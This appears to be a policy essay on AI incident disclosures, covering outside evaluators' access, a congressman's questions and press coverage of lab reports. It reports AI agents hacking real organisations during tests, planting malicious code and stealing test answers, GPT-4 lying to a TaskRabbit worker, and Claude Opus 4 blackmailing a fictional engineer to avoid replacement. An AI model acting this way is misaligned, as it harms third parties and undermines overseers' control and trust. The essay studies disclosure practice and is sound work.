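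Some critics think an evaluator that depends on a lab's invitation can't do this job. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the labs, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank has no power to remove its supervisors.

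Legal powers would fix several problems with METR's August report. An investigator that could demand evidence, as the NTSB can after an air accident, wouldn't depend on a lab's goodwill for future access. It could choose its own questions and dates, order a lab to preserve a model, and publish without the lab's permission.

The case for voluntary access is that it already exists and is fast. METR was inside OpenAI within nine days of the announcement and published four weeks later, while a government agency would first need a law, a budget and people who understand the evidence. Few people do, and many of them probably share friends with METR's staff. Even with legal powers, an agency would have needed AI models and a lot of computing power to read transcripts that long.

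Evaluators who work with a lab voluntarily can also criticize it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers a February report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. Anthropic kept working with METR and later gave it more access.

The concern that harsher reports would lead labs to stop inviting outsiders is a poor reason to keep access voluntary, though METR's footnote shows that the concern is real. If evaluators soften their reports to keep their access, readers can't tell by how much. The more likely labs are to withdraw access, the stronger the case for making it compulsory for serious incidents, so that a lab can't punish an evaluator for a critical report.

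The two approaches can work together. An evaluator already inside the lab could publish a narrow account within weeks, and an agency with legal powers could take over the few cases that justify a long investigation. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) makes a point that applies to both: they will achieve little without adequate access and resources, or if nobody acts on their findings.

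Outsiders can check some of a lab's account without its permission because they already hold part of the evidence. For example, Anthropic couldn't choose which transcripts AISI saw for its October study. But AISI's own decisions had helped cause the incident it was explaining, so it was hardly a neutral judge.

### What a member of Congress couldn't find out

Congress has powers that METR lacks, but it has mostly relied on voluntary requests. At a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents on September 30, METR's president said that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The labs hold much of that information.

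Representative Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic on August 10 with questions about the incidents it had disclosed in July, and asked for the logs. Anthropic replied on August 24. In a second letter on September 2, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient, listed what was still missing and set a deadline of September 15. Unlike a committee's subpoena, a single member's letter can't force a company to answer.

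His list is a good guide to what a well-informed outsider still couldn't learn five weeks after Anthropic's first statement. The table shows the main questions and what has become public since.

| Casar's question | Public answer by early December |
|---|---|
| Were the three incidents the only ones? | Answered in September: there was a fourth |
| What did Anthropic's follow-up experiments find? | Answered in detail in September |
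| What do the prompts and reasoning records show? | Partly: Anthropic released one redacted transcript and withheld the others |
| How often in the past year had internally deployed models acted outside their containers? | Partly: Anthropic gave examples of unintended actions in October, but no apparent total |
| When must staff tell leaders, victims and the government? | Anthropic promised criteria for public reporting, but doesn't appear to have published them |
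| Did anyone at Anthropic or Irregular notice unusual activity before July 23? Who reviewed the network logs? | No apparent answer, beyond the fact that the runs lacked the usual monitoring |
| Which of Anthropic's own systems could a compromised model reach? | No apparent answer |
| Will Anthropic publish METR's findings in full, and when? | No apparent METR report on these incidents |

The letter may not have prompted the September answers, because Anthropic had already promised further investigation on August 31. Anthropic answered the questions about Claude fairly fully but mostly left open the ones about the company itself: who noticed what, who was responsible for the logs, and what a model could have reached. The agreement between OpenAI and METR made much the same division between questions about the model and questions about the company. Labs seem more willing to let outsiders study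 their models than their management, even though the warnings that OpenAI's staff missed in May and June were a management problem.

Some of these facts are sensitive. For example, a public map of the systems that a compromised model could reach would help an intruder. Anthropic could still let METR check the map and publish its view on whether the company's protections were adequate.

Casar also objected that nobody outside Anthropic could test its assurance about its normal safeguards while the company withheld the logs. The objection is fair, and a lab making such a claim should state that only it has tested the claim.

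### What a disclosure should say about its own checking

A lab that mentions an outside investigator is borrowing the investigator's credibility, so it should be exact about how much it has borrowed. Its disclosure should state:

- **Who checked which claims.** It should name the claims that nobody outside the lab has checked, and say whether the investigators saw the lab's report before publication.
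- **Who set the limits.** This covers the dates, the questions, and any access that the investigators asked for and didn't get.
- **Where the evidence came from.** Readers need to know who selected the records, how anyone tested whether they were complete, and which AI models helped to read them.
- **What the investigators received.** Free computing and office space belong here as well as money, along with any other work they do for the lab.
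- **What the lab could change.** The lab should list its rights to redact, delay or veto, say whether it used them, and let the investigators say how this affected their conclusions.
- **What comes next.** If an outside report is still to come, the lab should give a date for it and explain any delay.

The first of these matters most and can be short. In August, OpenAI could have written: "METR examined how our agents behaved and reasoned, mainly between July 7 and July 13. It did not check our account of the damage, our safeguards or our response."

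## How does press coverage change what a disclosure says?

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI's report on the attack was 37 pages long and METR's was 91. Most people learned about the attack from news stories instead, and many probably saw only a headline. A lab controls the text reporters start from, though not what they write, and research on health news suggests that this text matters a great deal to the coverage.

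### Evidence from health news

Reporters often base their stories about new studies on university press releases. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 releases that 20 British universities issued in 2011 with the scientific papers behind them and with 668 news stories. The study counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than the scientific paper, for example if the paper reported that wine drinkers have more cancer and the release stated that wine causes cancer.

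| Type of claim | Releases that exaggerated | Stories that exaggerated when the release did | Stories that exaggerated when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause inferred from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Human relevance of non-human research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Exaggerated releases weren't significantly more likely to get coverage.

These are correlations, and press officers and reporters might independently overstate the same exciting paper. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with releases from 2014 and 2015. They found the same pattern for claims about causes and about humans, but not for advice. They also mention a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage, so exaggeration may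 sometimes help a release get covered.

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested the link in a randomised trial, *Claims of causality in health news*. Nine British press offices sent them 312 releases just before publication, and the researchers picked at random which changes to suggest. One change matched the headline and main claims to the strength of the evidence, for instance by using "may" for a correlation. Another added a sentence on whether the study could establish a cause. The press offices could refuse the changes. The researchers then examined 2,257 news stories.

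The effect was small. 56% of news headlines matched the evidence when the researchers had tried to align the press release's claims with it, compared with 52% when they had not. The changes made no significant difference to the stories' main claims or to how many stories included a caveat. But the trial was poor at detecting effects, because press offices rejected many suggestions and most releases in the comparison group already used careful wording.

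The differences were much larger when the researchers sorted the releases by their final wording. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release's headline did, and 32% when it didn't. Only about 20% of stories included a caveat about causation when the release had one, compared with under 1% when it didn't. This comparison wasn't randomised, so other differences between the releases could explain part of the gap.

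Careful wording didn't measurably reduce coverage in either analysis.

How much of this applies to AI is uncertain. A reporter with an hour to write about a lab's post will probably borrow its wording, as health reporters do. But a university wants attention for a modest finding, while a lab whose models have hacked a company will get attention anyway and would usually prefer less. These studies measured overstatement, and a lab is more likely to understate. So the findings are better evidence that the news will leave out facts a disclosure leaves out than that a careful disclosure will produce careful stories.

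### Two system cards that made headlines

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, briefly described a test by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit where METR began. In the test, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

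Business Insider reproduced the system card's bullet points, and Vice retold the exchange up to its last line, in which the worker solves the puzzle. Both were faithful to the system card, but the bullet points left out a lot. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later explained in *The TaskRabbit example* that people had suggested TaskRabbit to the model and helped it when it got stuck for seemingly trivial reasons. *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* adds that ARC had supplied debit card details with a $250 balance. The model's initial task was only to get a person to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service.

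ARC wrote that the excerpt got "more attention than we anticipated". The excerpt was easy to copy because it contained a complete story in a few lines, and reporters couldn't include conditions that OpenAI hadn't printed. The card did report that GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources on its own, but not in the bullet points that reporters quoted.

Adding the missing conditions makes GPT-4 look less capable but no more honest, because nobody told it to lie. Futurism made the model look less responsible for the lie by wrongly reporting that testers had told it it "should not reveal that I am a robot". Those words were the model's own reasoning, and the testers had only prompted it to reason out loud. The card's clumsy phrasing ("when prompted to reason out loud, reasons") made this mistake easy. The AI Incident Database overstated the model's independence by filing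 the case under AI "pursuing its own goals", although the testers had set the goal.

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 gave reporters more material. In one test, the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails implying that an engineer was about to replace it with another AI system and was having an affair. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said its replacement shared its values. Anthropic explained in the same section that it had designed the scenario to leave only two options, blackmail or accepting replacement. It added that Claude strongly preferred ethical methods, such as pleading with decision-makers, when these were available.

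TechCrunch's headline was *Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline* (2025), which sounds as if real engineers had received threats. But the story described a test set in a fictional company, and it ended by explaining that the test was designed to make blackmail a last resort. The BBC ran a similar headline, and its story also reported that the model could only choose between blackmail and accepting its replacement.

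Reporters included the conditions in these stories because they were in the card, but the headlines left them out. Anthropic had put the two-option limit after the 84% figure. It could have written that Claude blackmailed a fictional engineer in 84% of runs of a test whose only other option was to accept replacement. A reporter could still have cut the condition from that sentence, but would have had to do so deliberately.

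### Coverage in the summer of 2026

Anthropic wrote on July 30 that its models had reached the internet "via an open path" and had not deliberately tried to escape. The next day, Fortune's *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) began by reporting that the models "broke out of what was supposed to be an isolated testing environment". Nolan explained three paragraphs later that the environment had been misconfigured. Good Morning America wrote that the models "had escaped, the company said", then quoted Anthropic's explanation that internet access had been available all along.

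Anthropic's post made this mistake easier to make. It described OpenAI's breakout in the third paragraph and compared Claude with OpenAI's models in the fourth. It didn't mention the open connection until the seventh, and the words "open path" came near the end.

Fortune also reported that none of the three organisations had noticed the intrusions, although Anthropic had reached only two of them. The error was Anthropic's. It gave the correct number early in its post but wrote in its closing comparison that "the affected organizations had not detected the activity". Nolan also accurately reported Anthropic's view that Claude had believed it was in a simulation, but Anthropic withdrew that view in September.

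Two outlets ran nearly identical versions of an Associated Press story about the same incidents under very different headlines. PBS used *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026), and Fortune used *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026), though nothing in the text supports the cage metaphor.

AISI said its incident was "not a case of a model escaping". None of the stories below called it an escape, but they differed in which other details they kept. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* quoted AISI's uncertainty about "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", but left out the total of 122 runs and the finding that no harm resulted. Its opening also combined AISI's case with a separate one in which OpenAI's models broke into a real website. As a result,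 readers learned that the models "sometimes succeeded" but not that AISI's most serious attempts had all failed.

The Record included the 122 runs and AISI's request for caution, but it opened by saying that the agent had "planted malicious code in a real software project". The agent submitted the code, but a maintainer rejected it. Despite its headline, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) correctly called this an attempt.

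The table shows what six stories included in their leads (the opening paragraph, excluding the headline). The stories include *OpenAI & Hugging Face probe AI cyber security incident* (Tarre, 2026), an article on OpenAI's July 21 announcement.

| Story | Test conditions | Disabled safeguards | Harm | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nolan, on Anthropic | A test, but the models "broke out" | No | Yes | No |
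| Chan, on Anthropic | A test, without the open connection | No | Yes | No |
| Axios, on AISI and OpenAI | Implied by "testing firms" | No | Unclear which attempts succeeded | No |
| The Record, on AISI | A government evaluation | No | Overstated | No |
| Lagonsin, on AISI | A cyber evaluation | No | Yes, as an attempt | No |
| Tarre, on OpenAI | An internal evaluation | No | Only "a security incident" | No |

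No lead mentioned the disabled safeguards, but four of the six stories mentioned them further down. The two that never did were both about Anthropic, which had put them in the ninth paragraph of its disclosure. OpenAI had put them in the same sentence as its models' role in the attack, and AISI had put them near the top. Six stories are far too few to prove that placement made the difference, but the pattern is what we would expect from the health research.

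### When the lab's own headline misleads

Tarre's headline and lead took their vague framing from OpenAI's July 21 post, whose title presented the break-in as a partnership. They described OpenAI and Hugging Face as jointly investigating an incident, without stating its origin. The article's next paragraphs explained what the models had done.

According to a badly mistaken summary on NeuronFeed, the incident happened while the companies "were conducting joint evaluation work", and they contained it before it did significant damage. Hugging Face had no part in the evaluation, and OpenAI's post didn't describe the damage as insignificant. OpenAI isn't responsible for a careless summary, but someone who had read only the title of OpenAI's post could easily have made the same mistake about the evaluation.

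Axios ignored the framing and ran the headline "OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models". The headline made clear who had attacked whom, though it wasn't quite right, since OpenAI had mentioned a combination of models.

### What reporters added

Press coverage also corrected and extended the labs' accounts. On July 29, Forlini listed what OpenAI had not yet disclosed, including when it had realised that its models were responsible. She also noticed that OpenAI had used the word "including" before naming two models, which left open whether there were others. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had told Fortune that the company had named two models from a combination, without ruling out more.

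OpenAI's August report supplied many of the missing dates. OpenAI introduced the early signals with the phrase "the benefit of hindsight", but Axios put the missed warnings in its headline. The headline usefully changed the report's emphasis, because OpenAI's first statement had not mentioned any of the warnings.

The same day, Forlini pointed out that OpenAI's report still didn't contain the prompt its researchers had given the agents. OpenAI didn't respond to her question about it. Many outlets had repeated OpenAI's story of agents stealing test answers, and she also passed on METR's correction to it.

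Other reporters asked about responsibility. The Record asked the Cabinet Office, which oversees AISI, whether anyone had contacted the police about possible offences under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, and got no immediate reply. An unnamed source told Axios that evaluators had wanted internet access in Irregular's tests to make them more realistic, and that the companies had never fully agreed on procedures. If that is right, "misconfiguration" understated what had gone wrong.

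Reporters and editors can also overstate a model's innocence. One subheading in Forlini's July article read "The AI didn't know it was hacking, it was just completing a task". OpenAI had written only that the models were "hyperfocused" on the test, and METR later found that agents often recognised their actions as out of scope.

### Wording that survives retelling

Some of the best evidence on press coverage shows that news stories include numbers far more often when the press release does. In *The association between quality measures of medical university press releases*, Winters, Larsson and colleagues (2019) studied 507 releases from 21 universities in five countries, of which 170 got coverage. On average, 82% of the stories about a release gave figures for the results if the release did, and 6% if it didn't. For base rates, which tell readers how common something is, the averages were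 69% and 22%. This evidence is correlational, but the simple explanation is that a reporter in a hurry can copy a number much more easily than find one.

A lab therefore has to choose its denominator carefully. AISI's "10 of 122 runs" is informative about the test. Anthropic's 141,006 is less useful because it covers all the evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, not just runs of the exercises that went wrong. Nolan, the Associated Press and Good Morning America repeated the figure or a rounded version of it. A better denominator would have been the number of runs of the same hacking exercises with the connection open.

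Correlational evidence also supports listing what the lab doesn't know. In the study by Winters and colleagues, an average of 48% of stories mentioned a study's important limitations when the release did, compared with 11% when it didn't. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, found similar figures for caveats about causes, 46% and 10%, and no sign that caveats made coverage less likely. A specific unknown should be easier to report than a general warning that findings are preliminary, though neither study tested this. Axios could quote AISI's doubt about the agent's understanding because AISI had written it as a sentence that made sense by itself.

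News stories rarely include some details even when the source does. Only about 9% of stories mentioned a study's funding when the press release did. By analogy, few news readers will learn who set the terms of an outside investigation, so a lab that names the investigator in its opening should also state the investigation's limits there.

The advice to put the conditions in the same sentence as the act is partly an inference. The trial by Adams and colleagues gives it some support, because changing a release's main wording slightly improved news headlines. Most of that improvement came from releases where the researchers had suggested both careful claims and an explicit caveat, although the trial was too small to show that the combination mattered. Placement probably matters too. Samuel, Williams and Gardner (2015), in *UK science press officers, professional vision and the generation of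 expectations*, found that press officers cared whether a caveat was present but not necessarily where, while journalists doubt that people read whole articles.

By August 31, Anthropic had improved its wording. It wrote in one sentence that the models had reached the internet through a misconfiguration while "intentionally running without cyber safeguards for evaluation purposes", but it described the hacking in the sentence before. Anthropic could have combined the two: "During tests with our usual cyber safeguards off, Claude models hacked three real organisations through an internet connection left open by mistake."

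A lab could abuse this advice by filling its first sentence with excuses. The first sentence should include the conditions that change a reader's understanding of what happened, whether or not they help the lab. For GPT-4, those conditions are that people helped the model and that nobody told it to lie. OpenAI's remark about the Irregular case, that the conditions "do not reflect ordinary use", is an assurance about its products and belongs later in the disclosure.

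The case for a plain title is mostly inference. AISI called its post *Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing*, and one trade headline stayed close to it: *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026). The line underneath still said that the models "went rogue", so a plain title doesn't prevent dramatic language, though it does make the basic facts harder to get wrong. OpenAI could have called its July post "OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test". Axios ran much the same headline anyway, so the softer title did little to soften the coverage.
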